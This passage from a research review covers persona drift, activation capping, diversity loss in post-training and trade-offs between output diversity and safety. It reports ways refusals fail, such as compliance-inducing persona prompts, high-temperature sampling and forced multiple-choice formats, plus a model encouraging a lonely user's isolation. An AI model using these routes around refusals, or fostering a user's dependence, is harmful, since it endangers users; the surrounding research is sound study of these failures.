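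| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every method slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Intervening only after drift appeared had no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. The most effective method used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and write an instruction about what had changed. That model was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so part of the method's success may come from targeting what the test measured.

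One proposed cause of drift is that a model gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. If conversation length is the cause, an app that starts a new conversation for each story should have little trouble, while one that lets a child chat with the tortoise all afternoon would need to remind the model of its persona.

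Training a persona into the model seems to make it last longer. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates public meetings, reports that fine-tuned personas deteriorated less over long simulations than personas given only in a prompt. Some became easier to recognise in later turns. The training examples included earlier dialogue, so long simulations resembled the training data more than short ones did.

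### Drift in the trained assistant

Even the assistant persona can shift. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions from each copy. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. When asked for its favorite programming language, a model might reply that it has no preferences after the filler but answer "Python" after the real session.

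Of the 23 models, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely answers fitted the usual assistant style. In a larger analysis of 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first measured point and did not grow, whereas the simulated students faded steadily. The size of the shift is uncertain because scores from five model judges differed even on the direction of the average shift. Newer models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 5 shifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 barely changing.

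The real session also made four Claude models more likely to add commentary when told to output only a single command. A short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of the required format largely restored both the style and the format. On other formats, however, an exchange with the same structure that did not mention the persona worked just as well, so the reminder's content may matter less than the interruption.

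### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Developers who can read a model's activations can use them, rather than its text, to judge drift. In 2025, a team that included Anthropic's Jack Lindsey introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Software builds each vector from a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vectors to steer a model, monitor its character, or detect unwanted changes after further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work that built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them. In principle, such combinations could produce a set of personas without any prompts.

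*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with several Anthropic authors, examines where the default assistant falls among the characters a model can play. The researchers had three open-weight models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and recorded the average activations for each character. The axis runs from the average of these activations across characters to the average for the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers fall near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards are at the other.

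The researchers then tracked the models' position on this axis in conversations with simulated users. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant's end. Conversations with distressed users, or about whether the model was conscious, moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, so this drift seems to depend more on the subject of the conversation than on its length.

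Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52), but the character mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Limiting activations

To keep a model near the assistant, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold on the axis:

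h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the threshold. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 2, an activation of (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3) and one of (3, 3) stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would have moved both.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. This result is somewhat optimistic because they chose the layers and threshold using these same tests. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across three models, so a cut of that size would still leave about a quarter to a third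 of them working. Capping is therefore only a soft constraint on the text, even though it strictly limits one quantity inside the model.

Capping also helped in a few longer conversations. Without it, Qwen promised a lonely simulated user that it would be with them forever and encouraged their withdrawal from other people. With it, Qwen remained supportive but suggested contact with others. Capped Qwen also still played assigned roles while turning harmful requests towards legal alternatives, so a capped model asked to play a tortoise might stay in character.

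Capping seems most likely to harm the variety or quality of stories, but none of the four ability tests measured either. Bards and tricksters are among the characters farthest from the assistant, and requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from it. When the researchers steered a Llama base model towards the assistant, creativity, curiosity and open-mindedness appeared less often in its descriptions of itself.

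## Comparisons of training stages: where diversity is lost

Post-training constrains every assistant before developers add a grammar, a curated source, a steering vector or a persona. Researchers compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training to find where it loses variety.

### An early comparison

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The study used versions of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions, and drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs.

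RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of outputs for the same input. On some measures, it also made outputs for different inputs more alike, though the effect was smaller. But the RLHF models performed better, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the loss appeared in summaries, but the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity.

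### Similar answers from many models

Two years later, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in more than 70 models. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chats. For the 25 models they examined in detail, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

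Much of this similarity comes from sharing a prompt, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers with different ideas. Comparing finished models also can't show which stage of training made them similar.

The two groups disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one and so makes high temperatures safer. With it, 61.2 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. In an early version of their paper, they concluded that the solution had to come from training, but in a revised version they call training one part of a broader approach.

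Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is not evidence about other methods. They tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor. The most effective, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of directions that the answers covered in embedding space from 44 to 120. But it may not have produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that a model could not assign to any one idea roughly doubled.

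### Thirteen Olmo 3 models

The Olmo 3 releases make a closer comparison possible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows three lines of seven-billion-parameter models that share one base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning by two teacher models.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million examples by a wider range of models, without the reasoning.
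- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt from all 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, always at a temperature of 0.6.

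The table shows the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 figure for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct was trained from a Think model that had already lost 62 percent. Fine-tuning on the wider mix of examples therefore restored some diversity, but DPO then removed most of it.

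The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, meaning they were as varied as about seven completely different stories. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, probably because their training never rewarded good stories.

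A judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalise a plot for appearing every night. A child would be better off with the fully trained assistant for a single story, but might get tired of it after a hundred.

On the story task, Think's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Switching off Think's written reasoning raised the distance for stories by only 0.046 and did not appreciably change it on most other tasks, although accuracy on mathematics and code fell sharply.

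### Errors removed and good answers lost

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, the researchers took six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once among all outputs and once among the correct ones. Suppose post-training lowers the average distance among all outputs from 0.30 to 0.10, and among correct outputs from 0.22 to 0.10. The falls are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60 percent of the loss remains after filtering out errors. The actual shares varied widely:

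| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| HumanEval programming problems | Under 10% |

Post-training mostly removed broken programs on HumanEval, but on the instruction task it mostly made acceptable answers more alike. The second effect is closer to what the story app's makers should worry about.

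Losing variety among correct answers can also make repeated attempts less useful. On one algebra test, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both about 49 percent accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percent and Think's by 7 percent.

The researchers could not apply this filter to stories, which have no answer key. Some of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 may therefore come from losing incoherent stories rather than good ones.

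### Why checkpoints cannot settle the cause

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes the collapse to the composition of the training data, but its comparison shows only that data and diversity changed together. The Think and Instruct data differed in the number of teachers, whether they included reasoning, and how preference pairs were chosen, so any of these could explain the different results. Instruct training also started from a model already changed by Think's fine-tuning.

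The diversity lost at one stage also depends on how much diversity the earlier stages left. DPO may have had little effect on Think only because Think had little diversity left to lose, so the table can't show how much DPO would remove if applied directly to a base model. The two supervised lines ended with almost the same diversity, so even if their data affected when they lost it, the data may not have determined how much they lost in total.

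Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that varied the range of the training data directly. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories, each spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with a narrower range of topics. Narrow data can therefore cause narrow output, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

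This may also explain why larger assistants can be less varied. Springer and colleagues had Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Among the researchers' own models, those that fit the fine-tuning data more closely produced less varied output, and a larger model can fit its data more closely. Upgrading the app to a larger assistant might improve its sentences but reduce its range of plots.

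### A preference for typical text

Preference training can narrow a model even if its examples are varied, because people may prefer what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They represent the reward for an answer as

reward = quality + α × ln(base model's probability of the answer)

If α is above zero, people reward typical text more than its quality deserves. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating but could differ in overall helpfulness. People tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

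This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but not that all of the preference is a bias. Even when answers are matched on correctness, one may be clearer than the other, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful.

### What the training objective does

A typical RLHF objective rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

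A small β makes moving away cheap. The best possible solution gives each answer y a probability of

new(y) ∝ start(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

Adding the typicality term to the reward turns this into

new(y) ∝ start(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

Suppose the starting model writes about a lost hedgehog 50 percent of the time, a shy dragon 30 percent and a dragon's dentist 20 percent. The table shows the best solution for several invented settings. The last column gives the effective number of plots, calculated from entropy.

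| Setting | Hedgehog | Dragon | Dentist | Effective plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, α = 0, any β | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Equal quality, α = 0.6, β = 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| Equal quality, α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Equal quality, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.1 |
| Hedgehog better by 0.2, α = 0, β = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

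When all three plots earn the same reward, the objective does not change their probabilities. If β is small, even a modest typicality bias makes the hedgehog plot dominate, although the three plots are equally good. The last row has no typicality bias, but a small difference in quality has a similar effect.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this kind of objective, every option that starts with a nonzero probability keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only in the narrow sense that no option's probability falls to zero. At β = 0.1, the dentist story has a probability of about 0.0016, so a child who hears one story a night would wait about 630 nights for it on average.

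*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less diverse outputs to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common answers receive a smaller reward. In the best solution, each answer's probability is then proportional to its reward, so three equally good plots would each appear a third of the time.

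These formulas describe the end point of perfect training, which real training may never reach. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet the RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. Their rewards covered only some kinds of task, and training stopped long before the models gave only one answer to each prompt.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

App developers usually can't change a model's training, but they can change the prompt. With verbalized sampling, they request several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. For example, they can replace "Write a story about a bear" with a request for five such stories and their probabilities, and can specify that each probability should be below 0.10.

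Zhang and colleagues reason that asking a model for one story produces the most typical story, while asking for a distribution of stories produces a typical distribution, which contains several. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, asking for a distribution made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. It also raised human ratings by 25.7 percent and recovered 66.8 percent of a base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models.

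The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. When the models gave up to 100 answers, these were the shares of the possible answers that they covered:

| Model | Request for all answers | Original verbalized-sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|
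| Llama 8B | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 77.6% |

Listing facts differs from writing stories, and Zhang and colleagues found that their method did better than plain lists on creative tasks. A plain list is simpler, so the app's makers could try both. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories together increased variety but did not close the gap with base models. Yun and colleagues found that chat templates can also narrow answers, and changing the request does not remove that cause if the template stays the same.

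### Preserving the base model's variety

Companies that train their own models have another option. Annotation-anchored training separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it:

1. During pretraining, the model sees short labels before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. It learns to predict both the labels and the text.
2. During fine-tuning, the model sees labels before each answer, but training ignores its predictions of them. It learns to write better answers without learning to choose from a narrower range of labels.
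3. When it receives a request, the model writes its own labels and then an answer that fits them. The software hides the labels.

Springer and colleagues measured variety by the average entropy of eight story attributes, including the setting and the hero's name:

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
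| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest model therefore lost only about a sixth as much diversity as it would have with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 36.4 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for the ordinary version. The method depends on labels during pretraining. Without them, the one-billion-parameter model scored only 7.06, so a company can't get the full benefit by adding labels to a finished base model. The experiment stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training might make the stories less varied again.

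### Alternating between two models

Developers who can run both a base model and the assistant trained from it can combine the two without further training. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BACo that chooses between the two models during generation. In a test with Llama 3 8B, the base model gave 8.13 meaningfully different answers in ten attempts, but their average quality score from a reward model was 1.28. The assistant scored 7.62 for quality but gave only 2.58 different answers.

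The method's most effective version uses the assistant whenever the assistant's top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, it uses the base model if that model's most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. It switches models only between words. A higher threshold uses the base model more often and increases variety. In practice, the base model contributes most near the start of a story, where the hero and setting are still undecided.

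Combining diversity and quality, BACo improved on the best competing methods by 21.3 percent. Four expert raters also compared it with the assistant alone:

| Measure | *NoveltyBench* requests | Real chat requests |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, BACo (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| Quality, assistant (1–5) | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| BACo judged more diverse | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| BACo judged more creative | 79.6% | 61.8% |

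This comparison may overstate BACo's gains in quality. The assistant's outputs had an automatic score of 5.93, well below the 7.62 from the earlier test at default settings. Different requests may explain some of that gap, but the researchers may also have run the assistant at a setting that made its writing worse.

Pairing two assistants instead of a base model and an assistant gave almost no benefit, which suggests that the extra variety came from the base model. Favouring the base model too strongly sometimes cut answers short, so the app would need to detect unfinished stories and try again. It would also need to check whether the base model brought back unsafe content.

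### Fine-tuning towards human variety

If narrow fine-tuning data make a model narrow, suitably varied data might correct it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by comparing how often two answers match:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so two randomly chosen people agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, two of its responses match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Dividing the model's agreement rate by the human rate gives 0.82/0.5, or 1.64. A ratio above 1 indicates too little variety, and a ratio below 1 indicates too much.

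The researchers fine-tuned four small assistants, with two to four billion parameters, on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but small amounts of fine-tuning made it worse, and its ratio reached 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

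Fine-tuning on human-written programs can help both when a model's programs are too varied and when they are too alike. In one test, programs from two Qwen models were more varied than those written by people, and programs from two Gemma models were less varied. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human variety, and fine-tuning moved all four models closer to 1.

A mathematical bound supports this result. If p is the human distribution and q is the model's, the probability that two independent samples from the same distribution match differs between p and q by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q). A model that imitates the human distribution closely enough must therefore have nearly the same variety.

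For the story app, this suggests fine-tuning on stories by many different writers, then checking variety as the training set grows. The 3,000-example figure is a poor guide to how many stories that would take, because stories, unlike survey questions, don't have a few fixed answers. The makers would also have to choose a varied group of writers, since a model that perfectly matched a narrow group would be equally narrow.

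## Tests of the trade-off between diversity and safety

A company that restores its model's variety might also bring back outputs that it used post-training to suppress. Measurements can support the claim that current methods for making models safer have tended to make them less diverse. This claim is easy to confuse with a much stronger one, that no method could improve safety or diversity without harming the other. A single good counterexample would refute the stronger claim.

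In principle, the app could be made safe without losing any variety among acceptable stories. If software could recognise every frightening story and discard only those, the remaining stories would keep their relative probabilities, as in the ideal target for a grammar. Real filters and training are less precise, and also suppress stories that nobody would object to. The important questions are how much acceptable variety they remove and whether better methods remove less.

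### A frontier between the two

A graph with diversity on one axis and safety on the other makes this easier to discuss. Each method is a point. These figures for the story app are invented:

| Method | Different acceptable plots per 100 stories | Stories with nothing frightening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95% |
| B | 25 | 99% |
| C | 20 | 97% |
| D | 38 | 99% |

Suppose the app's makers know only methods A, B and C. C is inside the frontier because B is both safer and more varied. A and B are on the frontier, since choosing between them means giving up some variety or some safety. If someone then invents D, which is as safe as B and far more varied, the frontier moves and B is now inside it.

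A frontier drawn this way shows only what people have tried. Before D, the makers might have wrongly concluded from A and B that making a model safer has to make its outputs less varied.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a frontier for diversity and quality, the trade-off between base models and assistants described in the previous section. But quality is a poor stand-in for safety, because a well-written story can still be terrifying.

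### Six methods and five measures

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured diversity and safety together, along with factuality, conciseness and proactivity (whether a refusal also offers a safe alternative). They started with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and trained four versions of it on a mixture of general and safety preferences. One version used DPO, like the Olmo 3 assistants. The other three used different methods:

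- **PPO** is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.
- **KTO** learns from single answers labelled good or bad.
- **ORPO** combines preference training with more supervised fine-tuning.

A sixth option, best-of-N, involved no further training. It drew 16 answers from the starting model and returned the one a reward model scored highest.

The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer when it should have refused, at a temperature of 1.0. The first column covers requests from the collection used in safety training, and the other two cover requests from elsewhere.

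| Method | Familiar collection | New collection 1 | New collection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-N | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

A larger model rated the answers, and its safety ratings matched human annotators' 98.4 percent of the time. The methods looked fairly similar on familiar requests, but only DPO and PPO stayed reasonably safe on both new sets of requests.

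The methods barely differed on an average of three diversity measures, but on embedding distance alone, every method except ORPO produced less diverse outputs than supervised fine-tuning. The two safest methods therefore lost some variety of meaning, which fits the first claim. However, ORPO was safer than the starting model on all three collections without losing embedding diversity, so the starting model was inside the frontier.

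The experiment can't show that safety training caused the losses, because the preference data also covered ordinary requests. Separating the two effects would require training another set of models on only the preference data for ordinary requests.

Other abilities suffered more when the prompts changed. The next table shows how far each score fell, in percentage points, between familiar prompts and the first new collection:

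| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 12.5 | 43.9 |
| Best-of-N | 13.0 | 17.1 | 54.7 |
| ORPO | 15.5 | 17.8 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 12.8 | 8.2 | 49.5 |
| PPO | 18.8 | 6.0 | 21.1 |
| DPO | 10.3 | 17.5 | 30.8 |

Diversity rose by 4 to 8 points with every method on these new prompts, but fell by 5 to 11 points when the models summarised forum posts. DPO tended to write long answers, which helped it suggest alternatives after a refusal but made its ordinary answers wordy. PPO had the best balance between the two.

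False refusals were mostly below 2 percent. That is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the prompts were ordinary instructions and seldom resembled forbidden ones.

### Do remedies for low diversity weaken refusals?

Janiak and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 made all six methods more diverse without consistently making them less safe. DPO became slightly safer on all three collections. Higher temperatures are riskier. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at a temperature of 2.0, using sampling rules that discard very unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. The prompts were ones that a model refused when it always took its most likely token. Only 91.9 percent of responses were still coherent refusals. When each prompt was tried ten times, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at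 least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

Their remedy makes the decision to refuse before any random sampling:

1. The model starts a response by always taking its most likely token.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of known openings for refusals, such as "I cannot help".
3. If the text no longer matches any of them, the software discards it and samples a new response at the high temperature.
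4. If the text still matches when the response ends, the user receives that refusal.

This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3 percent. At least 98.1 percent of the prompts that the model would not have refused still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling, and the typical delay for them grew by only 2.2 to 4.3 percent. The method leaves the distribution of responses to those prompts unchanged. It is a real example of method D, improving safety with almost no loss of variety.

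Howard and colleagues' method would do little for the story app, however, because it protects the model's decision about the request, and a child's request for a fox story is acceptable. The danger is that the story becomes frightening partway through. The method also preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones.

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, passed a similar test. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, gave 353 harmful prompts to six models. The refusal rate was 98.2 percent with a direct request and between 97.5 and 97.9 percent with three versions of their method. The refusals varied, so a model asked about starting a forest fire might decline briefly, warn that arson is illegal, or appeal to respect for nature.

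The differences in refusal rate are smaller than the variation between models, so they may be chance. They would matter if real, since a fall from 98.2 to 97.5 percent means roughly 40 percent more failures to refuse. The prompts were also plainly harmful and undisguised.

Verbalized sampling also did not reduce factual accuracy. On 300 short factual questions, the model was right 31.0 percent of the time when asked directly. With verbalized sampling, the answer it rated most probable was right 32.9 to 34.8 percent of the time. These figures cover only the top-rated answer, so an app that needs a fact should not pick one of the five answers at random.

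Changes to training can also increase diversity while preserving safeguards. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes TOFU, a method meant to stop fine-tuning from neglecting rare examples. It increased diversity without raising the attack success rate of Qwen 3 and Phi-4. Both model families already had safeguards, and TOFU is not a substitute for safeguards in a model that has none.

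### Safe answers in many forms

Current models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so safety might still seem to require uniformity at least in refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, and half of its responses began "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared in only about 1 percent of responses.

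The researchers suspected that a fixed phrase is easy to learn and easy to lose. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. In one version, the answers to the harmful requests were stock refusals. In another, they explained what was wrong with the particular request and often suggested something else. All the models then had further training on 10,000 ordinary instructions, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own product. The table shows the share of harmful responses on a separate test:

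| Base model | Stock refusals | Specific answers | Stock refusals, after further training | Specific answers, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% | 28.8% | 74.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 10.5% | 86.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 35.1% | 79.8% | 60.6% |

The models with varied, specific answers were safer at both points. In a follow-up with Llama, over-refusal was about the same for both kinds of answer. These results are good evidence that models can behave safely without uniform wording.

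The results are weaker evidence that variety makes safety last. Every model gave mostly harmful responses after the further training, and Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose slightly more with specific answers (by 30 points) than with stock refusals (by 26). The specific answers were also longer and closer to the models' usual writing, so variety may not be what helped.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Leaving explicit refusal statements out of safety-training answers made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, and did not consistently make it less safe on tests that included attempts to trick it.

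### One unsafe story in a thousand

There is also a statistical argument for a trade-off. If each sample has a probability *p* of being unsafe, and samples are independent, then the probability of at least one unsafe output in *N* samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample independently has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of *N* samples is unsafe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is 9.5 percent for 100 samples, about 63 percent for 1,000, and over 99.99 percent for 10,000. An app that writes a million stories a month would need a *p* of about one in 100 million to keep the monthly risk of any unsafe story at 1 percent.

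Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such rare failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared the single most predictable response to each with 10,000 random ones. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

| Model | Most predictable response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
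| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because the same formula applies to the model that judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would report a harmful response for 63 percent of perfectly safe requests. Still, the models differ so much that judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the pattern.

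The argument does show that random sampling carries a risk that won't show up in just a few tests. An app that always took the most likely token would give the same story for the same request, so repeating the request would add no danger. But the formula does not include diversity. If one model has a single safe plot and another has a thousand, but each writes a frightening story 0.1 percent of the time, their risks are identical. A method for increasing diversity adds risk only if it raises *p*, as a very high temperature can, or if it leads people to draw more samples.

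The formula also assumes that every sample carries the same risk. If the 0.1 percent came entirely from one request in a thousand that always went wrong, a child who repeated one randomly chosen request 1,000 times would face a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent. Real risks do vary between requests. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

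Developers can estimate how often rare failures will occur without waiting for them to appear. The same researchers steered a model towards harmful responses, then gave each response less weight the more steering had raised its probability. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the riskiest requests in a small test to predict failures across up to a thousand times as many requests.

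### Fewer choices, less safety

Narrowing a model's choices can make it less safe, contrary to what we would expect if variety were the main source of danger. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models harmful requests as open questions and as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful and none was a refusal. With the open questions in Chinese, GPT-4o gave harmful help 1.0 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 never did. In a forced-choice format, the rates were 31.0 percent for GPT-4o and 72.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

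The researchers then added an option to refuse. These are the rates of harmful help with English questions:

| Model | No option to refuse | Option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The option to refuse greatly helped five of the six models, but Llama chose it only 2 percent of the time, so some models need more than permission. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues trained Llama on 210 such questions with refusals as the answers and 210 harmless questions in the same format. Its rate of harmful help on 60 new questions fell from 65 percent to zero, and it refused none of 60 harmless ones. An earlier attempt without the harmless questions had taught it to refuse questions because of their format.

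The study didn't measure diversity, and its formats differed in more than the number of choices, but it shows that a constraint can be unsafe because of what it leaves out. Nothing in the study enforced the choice, so a model could still refuse in its own words, and some did. A strict grammar removes that option. If a model gives a refusal 98 percent of its probability and the grammar has no place for one, masking shifts all of that probability to the other 2 percent. The story app's grammar, with its title and three pages, has this flaw. The makers could fix it by also allowing a page on which the tortoise suggests a different story.

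### What should be uniform?

Experiments can show how much a safety measure reduces variety, but not which differences are worth keeping. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation is good or bad only relative to a purpose. Factual accuracy and safety call for consistent outputs, while creative work and the fair representation of different people call for varied ones. One question can involve several purposes. For example, someone who asks how to manage chronic pain should always get safe doses and established facts, but also hear about a range of treatments.

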